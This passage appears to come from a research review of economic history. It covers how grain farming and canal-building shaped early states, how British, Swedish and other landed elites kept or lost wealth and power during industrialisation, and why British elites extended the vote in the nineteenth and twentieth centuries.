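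Mayshar and colleagues tested the idea on 1,248 societies that anthropologists had described before they industrialised. They scored each society on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Because rulers may push farmers to grow grain, the researchers used climate to predict which societies would grow it. They estimated that relying on grain raised a society by more than one level, roughly from a large chiefdom to a state. The potential productivity of the land had no significant effect once they allowed for grain, and societies that grew roots were about as hierarchical as those with no farming.

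Most of these descriptions date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states. The economists also studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Hierarchy increased where the new crops gave grain a larger advantage over roots, but not where they only made land more productive. This is better evidence that grain led to hierarchy, though it does not show that taxation was the reason. The direct evidence on taxes covers only 56 societies, and grain might also lead to hierarchy because villages need someone to manage a common store.

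In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson used the family tree of the world's languages to estimate the order in which farming practices, states, taxes and writing appeared. Grain farming tended to precede states, whereas intensive farming with irrigation and fertiliser was as likely to be a result of a state as a cause. Writing probably developed in societies that already raised taxes, which fits the idea that officials invented it to record them. Their research article, *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* (2025), cautions that some results rest on small samples and that interpreting the results as causal depends on the model's assumptions.

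### Canals and common needs

*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) identifies a place where two explanations for why states formed make opposite predictions. One is that rulers mainly wanted to seize food, so states should have formed where land was productive. The other is that people mainly wanted someone to organise work they could not manage alone, so states should have formed where that need was greatest.

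Around 2850 BCE the main river in southern Iraq burst its banks and changed course. Farms along the old course became desert, with little for a ruler to take. Farmers could save their land only by digging long canals, which required separate kin groups to cooperate. Allen and colleagues divided the region into squares five kilometres wide. They compared the squares that lost the river with those whose water supply had not changed, over five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE.

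Losing the river raised a square's chance of belonging to a state by 13 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 6%. The increase came from communities forming new states rather than from old states expanding. Losing the river also made a square 40% more likely to be served by a canal, and doubled the chance that clay tablets in the nearest city recorded tribute.

This is good evidence that people in southern Iraq formed governments partly to get water, but weaker evidence about the first state. Uruk had public buildings by about 3900 BCE, and Borcan and colleagues date the first full state to more than five hundred years before the river moved. So the people who paid tribute in 2850 BCE had already seen how a city government worked.

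Southern Iraq was far wetter when farming began, so Scott rejects an older version of the irrigation story, in which farmers in a dry valley needed canals, and therefore a state, from the beginning. Allen and colleagues agree that much of the region was marsh until about 3500 BCE, so their argument applies only after the marshes dried out.

### War between groups

A third explanation is that larger and better organised groups conquered smaller ones, and neighbours had to organise in the same way or lose their land. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin and colleagues tested this against other theories in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a databank on past societies, to compare 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best predictor of growth in the scale and complexity of societies was more productive farming combined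 with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

Iron weapons and cavalry spread in the first millennium BCE, more than two thousand years after the first states, so they cannot explain how kings first appeared. They may well explain why empires became so large.

Turchin's team and Mayshar's also disagree about farming productivity. Turchin's team found that it was a main cause of complexity, while Mayshar's found that it had no effect once they allowed for grain. Both may be right, because Turchin's team tracked how productivity rose over time and how large societies became, whereas Mayshar's compared the natural farming potential of different places.

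The evidence on grain and canals is easier to reconcile. Grain made it practical to collect tribute, and canals gave people in one grain-growing region a reason to pay it. In both cases rulers gained because it was hard for people to leave. A farmer in the Iraqi plain who resented the tribute could move into the desert and herd animals, but he would lose his fields. According to *The Origins of States*, a commentary on research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, states formed faster in rich places that were hard to leave. Schönholzer and François doubt that crop type was decisive or that elites simply imposed the first states.

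### Large societies that stayed fairly equal

Rulers of states did not always become much richer than everyone else. In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) used the same house data and found that the number of levels in a political hierarchy accounted for only 16% of the variation in Ginis. Larger populations did not reliably bring high inequality either. In Southwest Asia and in Mexico and Central America, the largest increases in inequality came after the first cities had formed, sometimes centuries later.

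Regional experts also scored how far each society concentrated decisions in a few hands. Feinman and colleagues found that this score and the number of political levels together accounted for 42% of the variation in inequality among sites with at least 50 measured houses. They identified 29 leading settlements, mostly cities, that had collective government and stood at the top of at least three political levels. Only two were more unequal than the researchers would have expected an autocratic capital at the same level to be. The more equal cities included Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley.

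The link between autocracy and inequality may partly result from how they were scored. The experts judged government partly from architecture, so a large palace could count as a sign of autocracy and also raise measured inequality in house size. A low Gini can also leave out some of the poorest people, because enslaved people's housing is hard to find. In Athens, citizens debated as equals, but women and slaves could not vote.

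Feinman and colleagues think that a government's source of income affected how widely it shared power. Rulers who controlled metals, herds or trade routes could grow rich without depending heavily on their subjects' labour. Governments that relied on ordinary people's work had more reason to share power and to build things that kept people from leaving. Feinman later studied the same question with the political scientist David Stasavage and others, and their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Scale Raises the Ceiling, but Fiscal Foundations Determine Whether Autocracy or Democracy* (Resilience, 2026).

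Rulers' need for soldiers may have had a similar effect. Kohler and colleagues found that places with iron smelting were generally more equal. Iron tools may have helped poorer farmers produce more. Iron weapons, which helped to build empires, were also cheaper than bronze ones, so rulers could arm far more men, who may then have been able to demand more in return.

### Who held power at the end

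By the time industrialisation began, kings, nobles, priests and large landowners held most of the political power in most farming societies. At the start of the transition to farming, power had been spread much more widely, at least in the more equal groups, where any adult could argue about where to camp or walk away from a bully. Ordinary farmers therefore made up most of those who lost political power, even as their numbers grew enormously. Most did not regain a formal say in government until industrial countries extended the vote.

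The new rulers sometimes resembled the old leaders. Before southern Iraq had states, the heads of large kin groups settled disputes and organised local work. Allen and colleagues searched 5,885 clay tablets and found that when states formed, government records mentioned these heads more often and used the word *lugal*, or king, for the first time. The king acted as head of a kin group made up of other kin groups. He had little direct authority over individuals and relied on the heads of those groups to carry out decisions. They had given up some independence but kept much of their old role.

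Kings also had to share power with temples. *The Origins of Political Institutions* links the balance of power between them to the climate, and reports that palaces depended less on temples during a mild period from 2550 to 2350 BCE.

Nobody knows whether the first kings came from families that had been prominent when farming began. Ancient DNA has identified some ruling families, but over much shorter periods. In 2017, the archaeologist Douglas Kennett and colleagues found that nine people buried over about 330 years in one elite crypt at Chaco Canyon, New Mexico, shared a maternal line. The average delay between the start of farming and an original state was ten times as long, or more than 120 generations. After that much intermarriage, an early farmer with any surviving descendants would probably be an ancestor of nearly everyone in the region, including the king and his slaves.

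## Did landowning elites keep their power during industrialisation?

Landowners in most of Europe kept much of their wealth and political power for several generations after industrialisation began. In Britain, which industrialised first, businessmen became richer than landowners during the nineteenth century, and landowners lost control of the government in the early twentieth, though many of their families stayed rich. This is the best-documented case of incumbents going through a growth transition, because officials recorded what people owned when they died, who held the land and who sat in parliament.

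### When business overtook land

Britain's landed elite consisted of a few hundred peers, who had hereditary titles and mostly sat in the House of Lords, and several thousand untitled gentry. Their relative wealth fell on every available measure, but the size of the fall varies greatly between measures.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland as a share of national wealth | About two-thirds around 1700 | Close to zero today |
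| Average estate of a gentleman, compared with that of a merchant or industrialist | More than three times as large in 1810 | 16% smaller in 1875 |
| Landowners among people who died worth over £1 million | 95% of 189 people, 1809–58 | 7% of 273 people, 1900–39 |
| Land held by the landed elite | 53% of England's farmland in 1874 | About 30% of England in 2019 |

*Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) brings together the figures for estates and millionaires from the economic historians Peter Lindert and William Rubinstein. Lindert's figures imply that the estates of merchants and industrialists grew about two percentage points a year faster than those of gentlemen.

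Rubinstein's figures probably exaggerate the change. For most of the nineteenth century, officials left out land when they valued a dead person's estate for probate. *Who Were the Rich*, in the London Review of Books, reports that only nine people who died between 1809 and 1839 left £1 million in personal assets. Most of the early millionaires must therefore be on the list because of an estimate of their land's value. Probate valuations also left out land held in family trusts until 1926, so the later figure may miss some rich landowners.

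Tax records independently support the later figure. The Economic History Society's *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'* reports that about 90% of the named millionaires on a list of Britain's largest incomes had made their money in business. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster, the richest aristocrats, came seventh and eighth. The shipping owner Sir John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, came first, with more than four times the income of either duke.

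Landowners lost much less of the land itself. In 1874, 363 people owned 24% of England's farmland in estates of at least 10,000 acres, and about 3,000 others owned another 29%. In *Who Owns England?* (2019), the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of the country. His estimate is rough because about a sixth of England's land was missing from the official register, and it covers a broader group than the largest owners of 1874. Even so, the landowning class has clearly survived, and it fell behind mainly because land became a small part of national wealth.

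### Rents, grain and taxes

Industrialisation at first made landowners richer, since growing towns needed food. Rents per acre more than doubled between 1790 and 1815, when Parliament passed the Corn Laws to restrict imports of cheap grain. Parliament repealed them in 1846, but rents still rose a further 37% between 1850 and 1878, according to figures cited by Doepke and Zilibotti.

Land rents fell by 27% between 1878 and 1910, as railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, but they were still about twice their 1790 level. Another series, adjusted for inflation, shows a smaller rise and a sharper fall. Merchants and industrialists already had larger estates than gentlemen in 1875, before rents fell, so cheap grain cannot have put them ahead.

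Taxes on inheritance became heavy later still. When the government introduced its modern estate duty in 1894, the top rate was 8%. It reached 40% in 1919 and 80% after the Second World War. Landowners sold a lot of land around the end of the First World War, much of it to their own tenants. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that they sold about a quarter of England, though others think it was much less. The historian David Cannadine compared the transfer to the Norman Conquest and the dissolution of the monasteries.

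Unlike the victims of those events, these landowners were paid. Thompson estimated that in the 1920s land yielded about 3% a year, while stocks and bonds yielded 7% to 8%. A landowner who sold his land and bought securities could double his income, but he gave up the tenants and local influence that came with an estate.

Probate records suggest that peers preserved their wealth fairly well. According to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), their average wealth at death did not fall during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to other people's. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. Peers' wealth was recovering by the 1980s and eventually returned to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, though not relative to the rest of the country.

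These figures cover only personal wealth, so they usually leave out a family's main estate if it was in a trust. Governments also gave titles to businessmen who were much richer than the older peers, and without their fortunes the average would have fallen between the wars. After that, the newer families declined faster than the older ones until the gap in wealth disappeared. The richest 1% of Britons held around 70% of the country's wealth before the First World War and under 20% by the 1980s, so the later losses were common to the rich in general and cannot be blamed on owning farmland.

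### Landowners who profited from industry

Some landowners owned what industry needed. In Britain, whoever owned the surface usually also owned the coal underneath. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the second Marquess of Bute built a dock at Cardiff that helped turn the town into a major coal port. In London, the Grosvenor family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, which it had acquired through a marriage in 1677, long before anyone could have planned for industrialisation. The Duke of Westminster on the 1928 list was their descendant.

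This fits Hanson's suggestion that industry raised the value of some of the old elite's property. But how much a landowner gained depended on the terms of the lease. Mine operators often paid a royalty on each ton of coal, so the landowner's income rose with output. London builders commonly leased land for 99 years, after which the houses passed to the landowner. A landowner who let a mill for a fixed rent received the same amount however much the mill grew.

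Most landowners preferred to let others run the business. Doepke and Zilibotti quote Rubinstein's description of them as "rather passive lessors and investors". Those who put money into mines or railways on their own land usually wanted regular payments and made no promise to finance later expansion.

The evidence on railway shares is mixed. The history blogger richardjohnbr (2008) describes close links between landowners and London financiers, which made it easier for landowners to invest outside their estates. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey argued in 1991 that by 1846 many landowners had diversified enough to have less reason to defend the Corn Laws. But during the eighteenth century the landed classes had bought few government bonds or East India Company shares. More aristocrats joined company boards from the 1880s, but Cannadine found that nearly all the landowners among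 them were short of money. They may have been selling the use of their titles as much as investing.

Landed families also gained a share of industrial wealth through marriage. The Sassoons, a merchant family from Baghdad who came to own more than a tenth of Bombay's cotton industry, married into the English aristocracy. In 1895 the ninth Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American heiress whose marriage settlement included $2.5 million of railway stock. Landed families could benefit from such marriages without having to spot the industrial opportunity early, as long as rich industrialists still valued a title.

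### Did landowners' habits hold them back?

Most of Britain's new industrialists came from the middle class, even though landowners had far more capital than anyone else. This doesn't fit many economic models, in which the rich gain first from a new technology when credit is scarce because they can pay for the machines themselves. Doepke and Zilibotti built a model to explain the British case, in which parents shape their children's tastes to suit the lives they expect them to lead, and tastes that had served landowners well for centuries became a handicap once industry arrived.

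One of these tastes is patience. A young artisan earned little during a long apprenticeship and much more later, whereas a farm worker's wage barely changed with age. In the model's numerical example, an artisan earns 1 when young and 2 when old, and a worker earns about 1.4 in both periods. A simplified version of how a person values these earnings is

value of a working life = (1 − B) × earnings when young + B × earnings when old

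B measures patience, the weight a person gives to later life. If B is 0.4, the artisan's and the worker's working lives are both worth 1.4. If the artisan's parents raise his B to 0.6, the value of his working life rises to 1.6, while the worker's stays at 1.4. Artisans therefore had a reason to teach their children patience. Workers had no such reason, and neither did landowners, because their rents arrived steadily throughout life.

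The other taste is for leisure. Parents who expect a child to live from rents help him by teaching him to enjoy hunting or music, while those who expect him to live from his own labour do better to teach him to tolerate long hours. Over generations, families sort themselves into classes with different habits, even if they all started out alike. This sorting depends on poor credit markets. If people could borrow freely against future earnings, artisans could spend some of their later income while young and would have no special need for patience.

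Doepke and Zilibotti then introduce a technology that rewards saving. In their simulation, artisans start investing immediately and landowners never do, so the artisans overtake them. The artisans' grandchildren inherit capital, work less and acquire the landowners' taste for leisure. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family. Similarly, a study of 1,149 British business leaders found that third-generation owners accumulated wealth more slowly than founders.

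The historical record fits much of this. Only 2.3% of the founders of large British industrial firms between 1750 and 1850 came from the upper class (the peerage and gentry), while 85% came from the middle class. The upper class made up about 1.4% of the population, so its members were slightly more likely than average to found such a firm, but far less likely than their share of the country's capital would suggest. Many landowners also borrowed to pay for their way of life. In 1847 one observer claimed that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged.

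Showing that upbringing was the cause is much harder. Most large estates were entailed, so the owner could not legally sell or divide them. An owner with a secure income and an estate he could not sell might borrow against it whatever his parents had taught him. Doepke and Zilibotti answer that landowners could have invested the money they raised from mortgages, but usually spent it. They also doubt that landowners simply lacked the necessary skills, since 22% of the industrialists' fathers were farmers. These points are reasonable, but they show only that landowners behaved differently, not whether inherited tastes, law or safe rents were the reason.

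### Sweden's nobles split in two

Swedish nobles who stayed in farming did rather well out of industrialisation. *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) uses court lists of what people owned and owed when they died. It compares the lists for just over 200 nobles in each of four years with about 4,000 lists for commoners. The last column of the table comes from the paper's counts of the nobles in each sample.

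| Year | Nobles' share of private wealth | Average noble's wealth as a multiple of the average Swede's | Richest tenth's share of noble wealth | Nobles poorer than the average Swede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 29% | 60 | 70% | 11% |
| 1800 | 8% | 22 | 58% | 26% |
| 1850 | 10% | 29 | 81% | 36% |
| 1900 | 5% | 19 | 82% | 40% |

Most of the fall in the nobles' share happened before 1850, when Sweden had little modern industry, so industrialisation can account for only the later halving, from 10% to 5%. The early figures are uncertain, however. The richest noble in the 1750 sample was 35 times as wealthy as the average one, so a few people can shift the total. The 1800 sample contained unusually few counts and barons, and Bengtsson and colleagues do not trust its figure for total noble wealth.

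The difference between titled and untitled nobles is clearer. Counts and barons were about three times as rich as untitled nobles in 1750 and nearly five times as rich in 1900. Over that period, land rose from 37% to 69% of the wealth of counts and barons. Among untitled nobles, farmland fell from half of their wealth to 30%, while loans, shares and other investments rose from 23% to 53%.

Swedish farmland became much more valuable during the nineteenth century, even though Doepke and Zilibotti's account might suggest that families who stayed in farming would fall behind. The average price of a standard unit of land rose about 19-fold between 1800 and 1900, while consumer prices rose a little over threefold. The land had become more productive, and a growing population needed more food. When grain prices fell late in the century, large estates could switch to dairy, meat and sugar beet.

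This weakens the idea that landowners had to behave like industrialists to stay rich. In Sweden, at least until 1900, a family could stay rich by inheriting a large estate and keeping it. This does not show that shares were a bad investment, because titled families began with more land and entails kept some of their largest estates together, while many untitled nobles had little land to keep.

Nobles also gained from giving up some of their legal privileges. Laws of 1789 and 1809 let commoners buy land that had been reserved for nobles and exempt from tax. Many nobles supported the change because more buyers meant higher prices. By 1850 nobles had sold around half of this land, but they had also bought a good deal of other land.

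### Elites removed by force

The French Revolution abolished noble privileges and confiscated the estates of many who fled. Yet most noble families "preserved the bulk of their wealth", according to the historian David Higgs, whom Bengtsson and colleagues cite. Landowners no longer received dues from their peasants, but they also stopped paying the tithe, a tax for the church, so those who kept their land could gain overall. Some of those who lost land later received compensation, which they could put into government bonds.

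French nobles kept most of their property through the revolution, but their share of wealth then fell as the economy grew. They held 30% of private wealth in Paris in 1847 and 15% in 1911, which implies that their wealth grew about one and a half percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's. The gap in Sweden between 1850 and 1900 was about the same, although Sweden had no comparable revolution. Both estimates depend on rounded shares, and French nobles were concentrated in Paris, so the match may be partly coincidence. But it suggests that two generations of slower growth can reduce an elite's share of wealth as much as a violent revolution that leaves most of its property intact.

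Prussia's landowners used the state to protect themselves. They survived the abolition of serfdom in 1807 and turned their estates into profitable commercial farms. Unlike Britain, Germany responded to cheap foreign grain by taxing imports from 1879. Many of these families still owned their estates in 1945, when the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany confiscated every holding above 100 hectares.

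China's land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s went further still. The Communists redistributed landlords' property without compensation and killed perhaps a million people or more. Landlords ceased to exist as a class. But in 2020 the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues reported that the grandchildren of the old elite earned about a sixth more than other Chinese people and had spent longer in school. Their grandparents had little wealth left to pass on, so the advantage probably came from upbringing, education or family connections.

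### How families fared

The historian J. V. Beckett reported that in 1980 about half of Britain's large landowning families still held all or much of the core estate they had owned a century earlier. In the Swedish samples, a member of the Ramel family was among the three richest nobles in 1750, 1800 and 1900. Otto Ramel, the family member in the 1900 sample, was also a banker and a member of parliament, but 87% of his wealth was in farming.

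These families are the easiest to trace. To follow the rest, the economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used rare surnames. If nearly everybody called Bazalgette belongs to one extended family, a researcher can compare the wealth of Bazalgettes who died in 1870 with that of Bazalgettes who died in 2000 without reconstructing the family tree. In a 2014 study of nearly 19,000 people in England and Wales who died between 1858 and 2012, they estimated that about 70% to 75% of a family's advantage in wealth passed to each new generation. At 75%, nearly a quarter of the original advantage is left after five generations, compared with only 1% at a rate of 40%, which is closer to many estimates from comparing parents with their children.

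Clark and Cummins attribute the difference to luck. A person's measured wealth reflects both the family's underlying status and accidents such as a bad investment. These accidents make parents and children look less alike than they are, but they mostly cancel out when wealth is averaged across a surname. Clark applied the same approach to Sweden and, according to Bengtsson and colleagues, found that people with noble surnames are still more likely than others to be doctors, lawyers or students at the country's oldest universities.

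The sociologist Florencia Torche and the political scientist Alejandro Corvalan argue that surname averages don't measure the mobility of individual families. The averages can stay high even if families rise and fall quickly, because people who share a surname may also share a region, an ethnic background or a reputation. Surnames also follow only the male line. In Britain, some landed families let a nephew or son-in-law inherit only if he took the family name, so a surname could stay rich because new heirs adopted it.

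This criticism is a serious problem for estimating how much a particular child inherits. It matters less for whether elite families as a group kept an advantage, because that depends on averages. They did keep one, though the English surnames belonged to rich families of all kinds, not only landowners. An individual family's prospects were much less secure. In 1900, 40% of Swedish nobles were poorer than the average Swede.

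### Losing control of Parliament

British landowners kept their political power longer than their lead in wealth. According to Cannadine, landed families filled most seats in the House of Commons until the 1880s and dominated nearly every cabinet until 1905. The last prime minister to govern from the House of Lords, the Marquess of Salisbury, left office in 1902. By then, merchants and industrialists had been richer on average than gentlemen for at least 25 years.

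British landowners did not always use their power to protect their rents. A Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. The prime minister, Robert Peel, came from a family that had made its fortune in cotton, and most of his Conservative MPs voted against him. He won with the support of the opposition Whigs, many of whom were aristocrats. Landowners could have taxed foreign grain again after the 1870s, as Germany did, but by then many voters lived in towns and wanted cheap bread.

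The decisive conflict came in 1909, when the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government won two elections in 1910 and then threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers. The Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act of 1911, which stopped them from blocking bills about taxes and spending and let them delay most others for only about two years. Landowners could no longer block taxes on their own property, and the steepest increases in estate duty followed.

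Swedish nobles lost their formal privileges earlier but kept their influence for a long time. Their monopoly on the 120 highest public offices ended in 1809, yet they continued to hold most of them. They had their own chamber of parliament until 1866 and remained heavily overrepresented among politicians afterwards.

British peers kept their hereditary seats much longer, although the seats carried less power. Governments began appointing peers for life in 1958, and these appointees gradually outnumbered the hereditary members. The *House of Lords Act 1999* removed 667 hereditary peers and let 92 stay. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended that exception on 29 April that year. Hansard's *Hereditary Peers* (2026) records the Lord Speaker thanking the departing members that day.

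Hereditary peers can no longer sit in the House of Lords by right of birth, but they can still sit as life peers. Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving* reported that the government had agreed to let an undisclosed number return as life peers. Macartney's *From aristocracy to 'assetocracy'* (2026) examines life peers' wealth and business interests and questions how much ending this right has changed who holds power.

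## Why did ordinary people gain the vote in industrial countries?

Ordinary people in industrial countries gained the vote mainly because elites feared revolt or needed their work, taxes and military service. They gained it late. Britain began to industrialise in the eighteenth century, but most men there had no vote until 1884 and most adults had none until 1918. Researchers disagree about which pressure mattered most. Industrialisation alone did not bring democracy, since some countries industrialised under dictators.

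### Sixty years of nearly flat wages

British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. The two growth figures imply a large shift in who received the country's income, because

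labour's share of income = average real wage / output per worker

Real wages rose by 12% while output per worker rose by 46%, so labour's share of income fell by about 23%. If it started at 60%, it ended at 46%. Allen's own series shows a slightly smaller fall, to around half by the middle of the century, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

Allen argues that the new machines raised the demand for capital, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners invested part of those profits. By mid-century investment had caught up with the technology, and wages then grew with output. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

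Gregory Clark rejects this account. He estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. Other economists accept that wages stagnated but blame bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, all of which made food expensive. Allen's model reproduces the stagnation without these factors, but that doesn't prove they had no effect.

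Evidence on health supports the pessimists. Boix (2023) notes in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. Average wages also do not show how people fared when their trade disappeared. Kishtainy (2025) describes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* how hand-loom weavers in Manchester worked 18-hour days as their pay collapsed.

Wages began to keep up with output around 1840, when fewer than one man in five could vote, so workers' votes cannot have caused this change. If Allen is right, the change happened because employers had built up enough capital for further growth to raise wages.

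### Who could vote, and when

| Reform | Men with the vote before | Men with the vote after | All adults with the vote before | All adults with the vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 10–12% | 18% | 5–6% | 9% |
| 1867 | 18% | 33% | 9% | 16% |
| 1884 | 35% | 55–60% | 18% | 28–30% |
| 1918 | about 60% | nearly all | 30% | about 75% |
| 1928 | nearly all | nearly all | about 75% | nearly all |

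These are rounded estimates. The first row covers England and Wales, where the Open University's *Parliamentary reform* counts about 366,000 voters before the 1832 Act and 650,000 after it. The other rows cover the whole United Kingdom. LSE's *History of General Elections* says about 40% of men still had no vote in 1885. *Democratizing from Within*, by Basu, Boix and colleagues, says less than 5% of men could vote before 1832, but that figure is closer to the share of all adults who could vote.

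The early figures are also slightly too high, because a man with property in two places could register in both. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, calculates that at most 16.6% of men had the vote in 1847, and that about 15% is more likely once double registrations are removed. The share varied greatly by place, from at most one man in 50 in the Irish county of Mayo to roughly half in Coventry. Many towns gave the vote to men whose homes were worth £10 a year in rent, a rule that let in up to 25% of men in Lambeth, in London, but only 9% in Stoke, where property was cheaper.

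Few of the British politicians who widened the vote in 1832 expected the change to lead to democracy. Thomas Macaulay, who had spoken for the reform, told Parliament in 1842 that universal suffrage was incompatible with property and civilisation. Working-class men became the majority of voters in towns in 1867, but many farm workers and miners did not get the vote until 1884. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, but only to women over 30 who met a property test, either themselves or through their husbands. Women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

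Other countries often extended the vote later still, but not in the order in which they industrialised. France gave all men the vote in 1848, when it had much less industry than Britain. By Boix's count, about a fifth of independent states in 1914 had competitive elections in which all men could vote, and women could vote on the same terms in only four.

### Fear of revolt

A ruling elite that expects poorer voters to tax it has an obvious reason to keep them from voting. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that elites gave way because they feared losing everything in a revolution. Elites could have kept their power by raising wages or handing out money instead, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have trusted them to continue once the danger had passed.

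Suppose a worker earns £10 a year, and the elite could raise this to £14 by taxing itself. A revolution would give the worker £12, because the fighting would destroy some of the property. If the elite pays only when it is frightened, the worker can expect roughly

average income = normal income + concession × share of years with a real threat

If workers are organised enough to threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect an average of £10.40 a year, and they do better by revolting while they can. The vote gives them less reason to revolt, because a majority of voters can insist on £14 every year. If workers could threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, they could expect £13.20 a year without the vote and would have no reason to risk a revolution.

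Surprisingly, the theory therefore implies that well-organised workers may be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. In the 1880s its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced insurance for sickness, accidents and old age, while parliament still had no power to choose ministers. But this reasoning makes the theory hard to refute. Without a separate measure of how often the threat was real, a historian can explain reform by saying the threat was rare and the lack of reform by saying it was frequent.

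The timing of reform fits the theory quite well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Rioters clashed with police in London's Hyde Park the year before the 1867 reform. In Sweden, the Conservatives accepted democracy in late 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and large protests at home. All these elites had had access to Enlightenment ideas for generations, so ideas alone cannot explain why they acted when they did.

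However, the vote was not always a reliable promise. France's parliament took it away from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after they had gained it, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Politicians could also exaggerate the danger of revolution to win over reluctant colleagues, so Grey's words show which argument he thought would work but may not show what he feared.

### A test of the 1832 reform

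*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether fear of revolution changed votes. In the Swing riots, between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and demanded money from farmers. Most of the riots took place between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, with the Whigs in favour and the Tories against.

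The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared constituencies with similar voting records, occupations, populations and degrees of control by powerful patrons. If fear mattered, the Whigs should have gained most where voters had seen the most riots.

Each extra riot near a constituency was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of its seats that the Whigs won. The average constituency had between nine and ten riots nearby, which implies a rise of about 4.5 points. The Whigs' average share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%, so on this estimate the riots account for about a third of the rise, though Aidt and Franck put it at about half. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none, the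 estimated effect was about three times as large.

Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning against the Tories for some other reason. To address this, Aidt and Franck used the way the riots spread. The riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and moved along the main roads, so a constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks helps to predict how many riots it had, and should have had little to do with its politics. With this method, each riot added 2.5 points. That seems too large, because it implies that the Whigs would have lost a lot of ground without the riots. The method is also less reliable when the calculation includes latitude and longitude, because travel time then predicts the riots poorly.

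The checks on the basic result are more convincing. The number of riots did not predict the Whigs' results in 1826 or 1830, before most of the riots, or in 1835. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference either. Voters seem to have reacted to what happened near their homes, although the election results cannot show whether they felt fear, sympathy or something else.

The election was also only one of five points at which the reform could have failed, and the Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform before the rural riots began. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually, "but not in 1832". In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), they studied an earlier hurdle, the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support were important in how MPs voted,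 while violence in towns had some influence and rural violence had none. Voters who lived near the riots may have been more frightened than MPs in London.

The rioters gained nothing from the Act, which gave the vote to shopkeepers and better-off tenants. Fear of labourers may have produced the reform, but it brought the middle class over to the side of the elite. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports similar results from nineteenth-century Europe and from Africa, which suggests that the pattern was not peculiar to England.

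### Elites who wanted drains

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the elite wanted a larger electorate for its own benefit. When few people can vote, politicians can buy their votes with jobs, contracts and favours, which leaves less money for things that everybody uses.

Imagine a town with 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. Sixty voters always support the same party, and the other 40 will support whoever offers them more. A politician can give each of those 40 a favour worth £25, or spend the money on drains worth £12 to every resident. Offering the favours wins the election, and the 60 loyal voters get nothing. If the electorate grows to 1,000 people, 400 of whom are open to offers, each favour is worth only £2.50, and offering the drains wins instead. So 60 of the original 100 voters gain from letting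 other people vote, even if those people could never have threatened them.

British towns badly needed sewers. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it could spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads.

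Direct help for the poor fell from about 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites offered the vote as a promise to redistribute wealth, at least before 1867, when most new voters were middle-class and did not want to pay for poor relief. Later decades fit their view better, since taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927.

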